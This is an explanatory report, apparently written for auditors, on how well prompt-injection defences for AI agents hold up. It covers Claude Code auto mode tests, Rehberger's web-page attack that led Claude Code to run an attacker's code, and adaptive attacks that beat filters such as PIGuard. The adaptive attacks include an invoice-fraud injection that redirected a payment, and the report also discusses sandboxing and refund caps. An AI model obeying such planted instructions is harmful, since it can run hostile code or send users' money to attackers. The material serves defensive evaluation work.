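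Two other tests measured the classifier more directly. In one, a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands. It would have let through 116, or 11%, the figure Willison singled out in his comments on the announcement. In the other, the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

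That 7% covers both attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks that Anthropic never saw. Among the unseen attacks, the stronger classifier caught about half of those previously missed, but missed about 2% of those previously caught. Anthropic cautions that these results don't show the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

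### Rehberger's attack and Anthropic's reply

The researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, tested how well the zero result would hold up against an attack aimed at this product in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026). He got Claude Code to run an attacker's code on the user's computer after a request to summarise a web page, by making a harmful route look like the natural way to finish the job. He reports success rates of 60% to 80% and warns that his sample was small.

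The test of the later attack was very small. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version succeeded in three of five and four of five. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports "up to 80%", which is the highest of the three results.

| Test of auto mode | What the testers counted | Result |
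|---|---|---|
| Paid testers' commands (Anthropic) | Dangerous commands that auto mode let through | 116 of 1,053 (11%) |
| Apollo Research (Anthropic) | Attacks that the strengthened classifier missed | 7% |
| Trajectory Labs (Anthropic) | Injections that reached the attacker's goal | 0 of 720 for each Claude model |
| Rehberger (Crosley) | Runs in which the attacker's code ran | 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 |

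Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate between 15% and 95%, so 60% is not a reliable estimate. But five runs are enough to show that the commissioned test's result of zero successes does not apply to this attack. If the true rate were 0.4%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be below one in a million.

If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack and it worked 60% of the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. Unless the software changed between the two tests, the 72 scenarios almost certainly contained nothing like his attack, and both results can be correct.

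Willison (2026) describes a side effect that a count of successful attacks would not show. In a few runs, auto mode's classifier let the malicious program start, then blocked Claude when it noticed the intrusion and tried to shut the program down.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and told him that the system was working as designed. Хакер's *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026) relays his account of the company's explanation. Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience feature for judging risk automatically, not meant as a full security mechanism, and said it does not guarantee that the mode will stop sophisticated injections or attacks assembled from harmless-looking steps.

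This is consistent with the August announcement, in which Anthropic concedes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company that uses Claude Code might list auto mode as its control against prompt injection and offer the zero as evidence that the control works. An auditor has good reason to reject that claim, since the developer does not promise that protection. Rehberger advises running the agent in an isolated environment, which limits the damage even when an attack gets past both the model and the classifier.

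### What zero successes can support

As with the repeated emails, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%. For 720 attempts, solving (1 − p)^720 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.42%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound.

If the true rate were above 0.4%, more than 95% of such tests would therefore have produced at least one success. The rate may be far lower, or zero, but this test cannot establish that. At 0.4%, an attacker with about 170 independent tries would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

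The chart that an Anthropic employee shared gives the result as "0.00%", according to wunderwuzzi. The second decimal place makes the result look more precise than it was, because the lowest rate above zero that the test could have recorded was one success in 720, or 0.14%.

The bound of 0.4% also depends on the ten runs of each scenario being independent. Their outcomes may well be correlated, because they use the same planted text, task and model. In the extreme case, the attack in a scenario either always works or never does, and the nine repeat runs add no information. The test then contains 72 observations, and (1 − p)^72 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 4%. Up to one in 25 scenarios of this kind could therefore contain an attack that works every time.

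The right figure probably lies between the two. Survey statisticians adjust for correlation by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is here the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%.

Nobody can estimate that correlation from the Claude results, because every run had the same outcome. All of Shade's successful coding attacks on Opus 5 came from 13 of 40 scenarios, which suggests that the correlation is substantial. The 42 successful attacks on Codex would be a better guide, because Codex was tested on the same 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs could show whether those successes came from five scenarios or thirty, and an auditor choosing between 0.4% and 4% should ask for that breakdown.

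Both bounds apply only to scenarios drawn from the same source as those in the test, and Rehberger's attack did not come from that source. If a tester sent the shop's refund agent 720 forged complaints and none produced a refund, the shop would learn something about how the agent handles forged complaints. Neither that test nor 7,000 more complaints would show how the agent handles instructions hidden in a delivery note.

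### When the attacker finds nothing

Another limitation is that the Trajectory Labs attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and every model in the published results was tested with these ready-made attacks. This makes the comparison between Claude and Codex fairer, because neither product was the target, but the test did not measure how Opus 5 or auto mode would fare against an attacker who had studied them.

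Letting the attacker adapt would not fully solve the problem, because an adaptive attacker can also fail to find a successful attack. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained language models to behave as if planted instructions were not there. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of injection attacks, the attack success rate against one model fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. The benchmark's attacks are static, so the researchers also tried PISmith, a program that queries a model repeatedly and learns to write better injections from the score of each attempt.

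For most combinations of model and defence, the score stayed at exactly zero. The program could not distinguish a nearly successful injection from a hopeless one, so it never improved. Dhouib and colleagues write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They left these runs out of their results and claim robustness only against static attacks.

An auditor can apply the same rule to any test in which no attack succeeds. That result can mean either that the agent is strong or that the attacker was weak. One useful check is to run the attacker against a system known to be breakable. The Trajectory Labs attacks succeeded 137 times against Codex with full access, so they were not useless, but this does not show that anyone tried hard to break Opus 5 in particular. To establish that, an auditor needs a record of how long skilled people worked on the actual product,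 what feedback they received and which approaches they abandoned.

### The tester's independence

Anthropic calls the Trajectory Labs test an independent evaluation and states a few sentences later that it commissioned the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) also describes it as independent. That description is partly accurate. Withholding the scenarios from Anthropic was a safeguard, because it prevented the company from training its models or adjusting its classifier on them.

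Anthropic was still the client, and it published the result when it announced a product change, beside a competitor's worse score. A company that commissions several tests can publish only the flattering results. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so here, and it did publish Apollo's 7%, but readers cannot check. Rehberger notes that the evaluation does not seem to have a published benchmark name. Outsiders would therefore have trouble repeating it.

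Rehberger has his own interests, since a striking result brings a researcher attention. He also chose his target and needed only one attack that worked. However, his claim is easier to check because he described his method publicly, and that matters more to an auditor than whose motives were purer.

Most outside tests of agents will be commissioned, because somebody has to pay for them. The shop's vendor can still protect the result by agreeing in the contract to let the tester choose the scenarios and send the full report directly to the auditor. The auditor should also ask for a list of every outside test that the vendor commissioned that year.

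### Reporting the number in an audit

Like other static tests, the 72 scenarios are useful for checking each new release. If an update made 1% of attempts succeed, independently of each other, 720 runs would have a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one success. It would be just as easy to spot a single scenario that started working in eight runs out of ten.

Testers can also use the scenarios to compare settings. OpenAI's automatic review cut the number of successful attacks on Codex from 137 to 42. Too few attacks worked on Claude for the same comparison to be informative. The scenarios will remain useful as long as developers cannot train on them and Trajectory Labs replaces attacks that no longer work on any product.

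Anthropic disclosed most of the facts that a careful reader needs, but some of them are in a footnote and others are several paragraphs away from the zero. An auditor could have put them in one place:

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code 2.1.205, with auto mode on. No attack succeeded. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all runs are independent and 4% if the ten runs of each scenario always have the same outcome. The attacks had been optimised against Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to Opus 5 or to auto mode. With auto mode off, 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. The test did not cover other kinds of attack or the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension.

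The statement should also include how often the agent finished its legitimate task, which Anthropic does not report for these runs. Dhouib and colleagues consider such a figure essential because an agent that stops using its tools is useless, even though it is hard to attack.

An auditor would also have to find out which version of Claude Code customers were running and what had changed since 2.1.205. Anthropic's release notes for Opus 5 in Claude Code mention version 2.1.219 or later, although this may refer only to the model's fast mode. On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, and that the published data applied only to Claude Code.

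## Input filters against attackers who adapt

Anthropic built its own probes to scan what Claude Code reads. The vendor of the shop's refund agent is more likely to download a free injection classifier or rent a filter from a security company. Developers of such filters often report that their filters stop nearly every attack in a standard test set, but researchers who revised their attacks in response to the filters got through far more often.

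### Where a filter sits

An agent receives text from user messages, retrieved pages and documents, and tool results. A filter can inspect any of these, but one that inspects only user messages misses indirect injection. At the shop, such a filter would pass an employee's harmless request and never inspect the delivery note with the planted instruction, which arrives later as a tool result.

When a filter flags something, the software can reject the whole input, delete the suspicious part, hold the input for an employee to review, or only raise an alert. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three filters over tool results one sentence at a time and deleted the flagged sentences before the agent read the rest. At the shop, deletion would keep most of a customer's email, but it might remove the sentence with the order number.

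### Rules, classifiers and second models

The simplest filters are fixed rules. A rule might reject any email that tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions, or any message above a certain length. Rules are fast and predictable, but an attacker can often get around them by rewording the message.

A trained classifier is usually a small language model that has learned from examples of harmless text and known attacks. It gives each new text a score. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and the academic project PIGuard all work this way.

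Other filters use a large language model. PromptArmor prompts an ordinary model to remove injected instructions from outside text. DataFilter uses a model trained to do this and also gives it the user's request. DataSentinel gives a model the suspicious text along with a secret word to repeat, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the word. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to the outside text.

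A filter blocks an input when the classifier's score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the shop's filter scores emails from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.8. An angry customer's email saying "you must refund me today, whatever your colleague said" might score 0.7 and get through. If the vendor lowers the threshold to 0.6, the filter catches more attacks but also blocks the customer's email.

A system can also use two thresholds. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's proposed actions instead of its inputs, and gives high scores to actions that fit the user's request. It approves actions that score 0.8 or above, blocks those at 0.5 or below, and asks the user about the rest. An input filter could hold borderline emails for an employee in the same way. Liang and colleagues warn that their score is not a calibrated probability, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the action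 is safe. An auditor therefore needs the error rates that testers measured at the chosen threshold.

The delay depends mostly on whether the filter calls a large model. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports times for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack. The agent took 11.5 seconds per task on average with no defence, 6.7 to 10.1 seconds with one of three small classifiers, and 16.6 to 25.8 seconds with MELON, PromptArmor or Data Sentinel. It was faster with the classifiers because they removed text it would otherwise have processed, so these times do not isolate the delay the filters add. Ten extra seconds would be noticeable to a customer in a live chat but hardly matter for an agent that answers emails.

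### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

All the attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, kept the most promising versions and used them to write the next ones. The researchers did this in four ways:

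- **Gradients.** They used the model's internal calculations to find changes in wording that made a harmful answer more likely. They consider this method unreliable for language models and used it against one defence only.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model had five tries per session, with a score after each one, and training then adjusted the model towards whatever had scored well. It ran 32 sessions for each sample and had the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
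- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote variations on earlier attempts, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. The search stopped after 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. After each attempt they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was active.

Three of the defences rely on prompts. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO, a safety prompt against jailbreaks, failed against 98% of the reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of the gradient attacks.

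Training the model on known attacks did no better. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, and StruQ, an injection defence. Against MetaSecAlign, another injection defence, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on keeping some information secret from the attacker. The researchers got past Data Sentinel every time and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when designed without knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95% with that knowledge.

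The remaining four are filters. These are the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Filter | Static attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

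PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the static attack. PIGuard stopped that attack completely and resisted the search best, but with it the agent finished only about half as many harmless tasks. The median leaves out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so it understates how much PIGuard slowed the attacker.

The search attack received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which few criminals would have. The human participants did not get those scores but still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting. Many successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful. One presented deleting a file as routine record-keeping after a calendar change. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors cannot flag such texts without many more false alarms, and found that combining several filters did not solve the problem.

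Of the 29 scenarios that both the search and the participants attempted, the search broke 69%, and at least one participant broke each scenario. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%, so the 100% figure is for the participants as a group. Most submissions failed, and with PromptGuard on, between 1.0% and 23.8% succeeded, depending on the model.

### AutoDojo

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. It learned only how often an injection had succeeded, which a fraudster could work out by counting the payments that arrive. It did not know which defence was active or what the user had asked for.

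In each round, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed a ranking of earlier attempts, suggested why they had worked or failed, and wrote a new injection. The researchers then tested it on several user requests that would lead the agent to read the same text. They allowed six rounds for each attack goal. The main experiment paired 57 harmless tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel with 21 attack goals, for 389 cases.

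Ma and colleagues tested ten defences: two that change the prompt, four filters, and four "system-level" defences, which restrict what the agent can do. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Class | Defence | Static attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Prompt | Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
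| Prompt | Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Filter | DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| System | Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| System | DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| System | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| System | ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

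PIGuard blocked every static attack, but about 109 of the 389 adapted attacks succeeded. In banking, the area closest to the shop's refunds, the attacks' success rate was 56.3%, not far below the 67.4% with no defence. Nasr and colleagues left banking out of their tests because they considered it less realistic for current agents.

In one banking case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wanted the money to go to a different account. The static attack was a message addressed to the AI assistant, and PIGuard deleted nearly all of it. The adapted attack used a trick that also works on people, known as invoice fraud. It looked like part of the bill and said that the payee's account had changed. No sentence read like an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard let the whole text through and the agent paid the attacker.

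The adapted attacks sometimes did worse than the static one because the researchers did not let the attacker reuse an existing injection. A real attacker could use whichever attack works better, so it is safer to plan with the higher of the two figures.

System-level defences held up better than the other two classes. Adapted attacks succeeded in at most 9.0% of cases against any of the four, across all five models in the main experiment. These defences limit which tools the agent can call or where the values in a call may come from, rather than relying only on recognising malicious wording. DRIFT also uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions. The defences reduce performance on harmless tasks by anywhere from 3.5 percentage points for Progent to 40.4 for CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini.

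Several of the researchers developed ROPE, which did well, so they had a stake in that result. But two of the researchers also helped develop PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

GPT-4o-mini was an old and easily fooled model by 2026, and the 28.0% does not carry over to newer models. With PIGuard on, adapted attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% against GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's rate with no defence was only 1.8%, so its low rate is mostly due to the model rather than the filter. A vendor that reports a low rate for its agent with a filter should also report the rate without it.

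PIGuard also let through more attacks when the user's request left more to outside text. It let through 17.3% when the request stated the action and all its details, 31.1% when the agent had to read some details from outside text, and 54.2% when outside text determined the action itself. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but the other filters that had looked strong show the same order. "Refund £45 on this order" is therefore a safer request than "do whatever the emails in this folder ask for".

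Neither more computing power nor inside knowledge of the filter raised the attacker's success rate much. Twelve rounds instead of six raised the rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. When the attacker also received PIGuard's scores, the rate fell to 23.4%, because the attacker wrote texts that passed the filter but no longer made the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter, but they used other models, other tasks and far more queries, so their figure is not directly comparable.

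### False alarms

Attacks are rare among the inputs of a busy agent, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. Suppose a filter inspects a million inputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. It detects 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. Each day, it catches 95 of the 100 malicious inputs and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

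Fewer than one alarm in 100 is then real. If an employee needs two minutes to check each alarm, a day's alarms take about 336 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. If the filter blocks inputs automatically, it blocks about 10,000 harmless ones a day.

In general, if a share π of inputs is malicious and the filter detects a share d of them, with a false positive rate of f, the share of alarms that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). Perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms from 0.94% to only 0.99%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. A vendor that advertises better detection may therefore be improving the rate that matters less to the staff who handle the alarms.

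The work of checking alarms also depends on email volume. At the same rates, a shop that receives 1,000 emails a day would get one malicious email every ten days and about ten false alarms a day, which one employee could check.

A filter is more likely to raise a false alarm when a task involves many tool calls, because there are more results to inspect. If a task produces 20 tool results and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of benign tasks will trigger at least one. This may partly explain why agents complete fewer tasks when filters inspect every tool result. On a second set of tasks in AutoDojo, PIGuard reduced the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed from 36.7% to 5.0%.

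Some kinds of harmless text are especially likely to trigger false alarms. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, compared the guardrails of several platforms and found that they commonly misclassified code review requests. The shop's vendor should test its filter on real complaints from angry customers, because their messages often contain commands.

The figure of five missed attacks also holds only if attackers do not try again. If each email has an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, an attacker who sends 14 has about an even chance of getting at least one through.

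### Tests of commercial firewalls

Security companies sell filters for language models as "AI firewalls". The testing laboratory SecureIQLab announced a comparison of up to 20 vendors in March 2026. Its *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes 32 scenarios. Eight cover inputs, 13 cover outputs and three cover retrieved documents. The other eight check for false positives with harmless material such as quoted attacks, business identifiers and text in several languages. Products lose marks if they block an attack without logging it.

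SecureIQLab planned to start this comparison in April and have results in time for the Black Hat USA security conference, but searches have turned up none. Even good results would answer only part of the shop's question. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) excludes stand-alone firewalls for agents, and its scenario on excessive agency covers unsafe plugin calls but not the software that runs an agent as a whole.

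SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports results for a different type of product, cloud services that protect websites and APIs. Of the 12 services it covers, nine scored 100% on prompt injection and the lowest scored 35%. SecureIQLab leaves these scores out of each product's overall security score, so a buyer who compares only overall scores would miss the difference.

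Every product in that test faced the same 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests, which makes the comparison fair but means that nobody adapted the attacks to a particular product. A score of 100% therefore only measures performance against static attacks, as PIGuard's perfect result did. SecureIQLab (2026) says that the platform for its comparison of AI firewalls generates and adapts scenarios instead of running fixed scripts. If the platform adapts to each product's responses, the results will be more informative about each firewall but harder to compare.

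F5, which sells security software, reports that its AI Guardrails product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks (98.36%) in a test it commissioned from SecureIQLab. The attacks fell into ten categories, including toxic output, so the overall figure is not a rate for prompt injection. A product that blocked every input would score 100%, so a buyer also needs the false positive rate at the same settings to interpret the result.

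### The case for and against filters

A small classifier is cheap and adds little delay, and a vendor can install one without changing the model. It can also stop common attacks, which matters because most of the injections Google found on public web pages were crude. In tests by He and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Flash, PromptArmor cut the average success rate of four static attacks from 16.9% to 0.5%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 57.6% to 54.4%.

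Filters are useful even when they do not stop a determined attacker. PIGuard raised the median number of queries before the search attack's first success from 13 to 46. If the filter logs each failed attempt and someone reads the log, the shop has more chances to notice the attacker and block the account. AIUC-1's requirement B002, on detecting attacks, covers this kind of warning. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

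The main objection to filters is that they give false assurance. A vendor can truthfully report that its filter blocked every attack in a well-known benchmark, and a buyer may take this to mean that injections no longer work. The vendor may then see less need for a refund limit or an employee's approval. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier. In tests reported by He and colleagues, defences that did well against fixed attacks let through 29.5% to 82.0% of adapted ones. They were promoting a rival defence, but experiments by Nasr's and Ma's teams support the same conclusion.

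A filter is still worth having if it stops crude attacks, rarely interrupts honest customers and keeps a log. But it is poor evidence that the agent cannot make a fraudulent payment, because an attacker only needs to find wording that the filter's developers did not anticipate.

### Evidence to ask for

A screenshot of the settings, the typical evidence for AIUC-1's filtering requirement B005, shows that a filter is on. An auditor who wants to know what the filter is worth should ask the vendor for more:

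- **Coverage.** A list of every route by which text reaches the model, with log entries showing that the filter inspects each one. The auditor can place a harmless test injection in a delivery note and check whether it appears in the log.
- **Configuration.** The filter's version, its threshold, and what happens after a hit. The auditor should also ask what the agent does when the filter crashes or takes too long, since some systems carry on without it.
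- **Error rates.** Detection and false positive rates at the threshold in use, with the number of inputs behind each. The harmless inputs should come from the vendor's own traffic. To support a claim that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the vendor needs about 3,000 harmless inputs without a single false alarm.
- **An adaptive test.** Results from testers who adapted their attacks to this agent and filter, with the filter on and off, and the number of harmless tasks the agent completed in each case.
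- **Handling of alarms.** A sample of alarms traced from the log to an employee's decision, including how long the decision took and whether the payment had already gone out.
- **Changes.** The date of the last test, and any change since then to the filter, its threshold, the model or the agent's tools.

The auditor should also ask how much the agent could pay out if an injection got past the filter, because the filter's error rates don't limit that amount.

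## Limits on agent actions: Progent, CaMeL and permission rules

If an injection gets past the filter and deceives the model, the shop's loss depends on which of the model's requests the surrounding software carries out. This software enforces the action limits, so they apply even when the model is following an attacker's instructions.

### A refund request, check by check

Suppose a customer's email has led the model to request a £45 refund on an order that does not qualify. The vendor's software can run five checks on the request before any money is paid.

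The software first looks for the tool on an allow-list, which names every tool the agent may use. The refund agent's list might have three tools, for looking up an order, refunding it and replying to the customer. A request to reset a customer's password would fail this check. The refund tool is on the list, so the refund request goes on to the next check.

A parameter check then confirms that the order named in the call exists and belongs to the person who sent the email, and that the amount is no more than that person paid. It is safest not to let the model choose the card number. If the software always refunds the card used to pay for the order, an email claiming that the customer's bank details have changed has no effect.

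The next rules cap the value and number of refunds, here at £50 each and 20 a day. The software keeps the count in a database that the agent cannot edit.

A policy decision combines several facts, such as whether the order is still within the returns period and whether the customer has already had a refund. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the software first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and leaves the rest to a person. The paper sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The shop might let a £45 refund through and send a £400 one to an employee.

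For a high-impact action, the employee sees the order, the amount and the customer's photograph, and approves or refuses the request. If the employee approves, the software should carry out exactly the request it displayed. If the amount changes afterwards, the employee has to approve the new amount.

The agent must not be able to change these rules. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which coding agents can read logs and edit the user's project files without asking. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always requires approval, because an agent could otherwise alter its own permission settings.

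### Sandboxes, credentials and outbound traffic

These checks work only on requests that pass through them. An agent that can run its own code might contact the payment service directly instead of using the refund tool. A sandbox prevents this by running the code in an isolated environment, with access only to the files and network connections it needs.

Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a program that has the operating system enforce an allow-list from the moment the agent starts, so the model cannot override it. The agent OpenClaw can run its tool calls in containers, but its documentation says this is "not a perfect security boundary". The containers are optional, so an auditor has to check that the vendor turned them on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

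Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. Instead of giving the agent a permanent key to the payment service, the vendor can keep that key elsewhere and issue a temporary one that expires after ten minutes and works for a single order. A temporary key does little to stop a deceived agent from misusing it while it is valid, so the vendor also needs the caps.

The vendor can also block outbound traffic to every address the agent does not need. That would stop the agent from sending order records to an attacker's website, unless an approved service relayed them, as one did in EchoLeak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. The refund agent has to answer customers, so the software, not the agent, should set the recipient, and it should limit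 the order data the agent can read.

### The most the shop can lose

With a cap of £50 a refund and 20 refunds a day, the agent can pay out at most £1,000 a day, even if every injection succeeds. Suppose 1% of malicious emails work. An attacker who sends 100 can expect one refund, worth up to £50. An attacker who sends 10,000 in a day would expect 100 refunds, worth up to £5,000, but the software stops after 20. A better filter would reduce the expected loss from the smaller attack but not the £1,000 maximum.

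If nobody notices, the maximum reaches £30,000 over 30 days, so the software should alert an employee whenever the agent hits its daily cap.

The calculation also depends on how the software counts refunds. If the vendor runs ten copies of the agent and each keeps its own count, the maximum is £10,000 a day. If the count resets at midnight, an attacker can get 20 refunds just before and 20 just after. Two requests that arrive at the same moment may both read a count of 19 and both go through. If the agent can issue vouchers too, the shop needs a separate cap for them.

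Honest customers will sometimes reach the cap. If the shop makes an average of 12 legitimate refunds a day and they arrive independently, it will need more than 20 on about 1% of days, or about four days a year. Employees can handle the excess. An attacker who used up the allowance by 9 a.m. would cause more disruption, because an employee would have to handle every later refund that day.

A cap on the daily total may limit losses more tightly. If legitimate refunds average £20, a normal day's total is £240, and a £500 cap would halve the maximum loss while rarely affecting anyone.

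### Progent

A customer-service agent does much the same job all day, so the vendor can write its rules in advance. A general assistant might book a flight in one conversation and summarise emails in the next, and rules loose enough to allow both would stop very few attacks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new policy for each task.

A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice". When the agent requests a tool call, ordinary software checks it against the rules that forbid calls, then against those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent gets an error message explaining the refusal and can try something else.

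In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it reads any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. Since an injection could influence those proposals, Progent checks each one with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool calls that the old one blocked. Any other change requires approval.

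In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. Alice's list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading emails and posting messages, which requires approval. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow messages only to that user. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow sending emails, and adding that permission would require approval, so the attack fails unless the approver mistakenly grants it.

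Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. In both tests, the software automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the model rarely proposed a harmful permission, but are little evidence of the approval step's value. When a security-conscious reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

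An organisation can add fixed rules that take priority over the policy for each task, and the shop's £50 cap would be one of these. But Progent's rules refer only to the tool and arguments of the current call, so the vendor would need separate software to count 20 refunds a day.

### An independent test of Progent

Nasr and colleagues had broken most of the filters and prompt defences they attacked by adapting to them, but it was still unclear whether a system like Progent would do better. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues reported a small test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They tried AgentDojo's standard attack, with and without Progent, on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with publicly available weights. Their adaptive attack also described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised,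 in the hope that Progent's policy-writing model would permit it.

| Application | Attacks succeeded, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

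The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack's gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the result may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They did not test an optimised attack or one that used only tools the policy already allowed.

With Progent, the agent completed the same number of banking tasks as before, but fewer than half as many Slack tasks and about half as many workspace tasks, which cover email, calendars and files. No attack succeeded in the workspace tests even without Progent, so Progent roughly halved the agent's usefulness there without measurably improving security. It also raised the number of model calls per task about fifteenfold.

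Part of this loss of usefulness may come from the choice of model. The same small model wrote the policies, whereas Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, and a weaker model may be more likely to omit a tool the agent needs. The test also covered only eight user tasks per application, although three runs gave similar results. The study has not been peer reviewed. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, so they had a reason to welcome the low attack rates but not to exaggerate the loss of usefulness.

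### CaMeL

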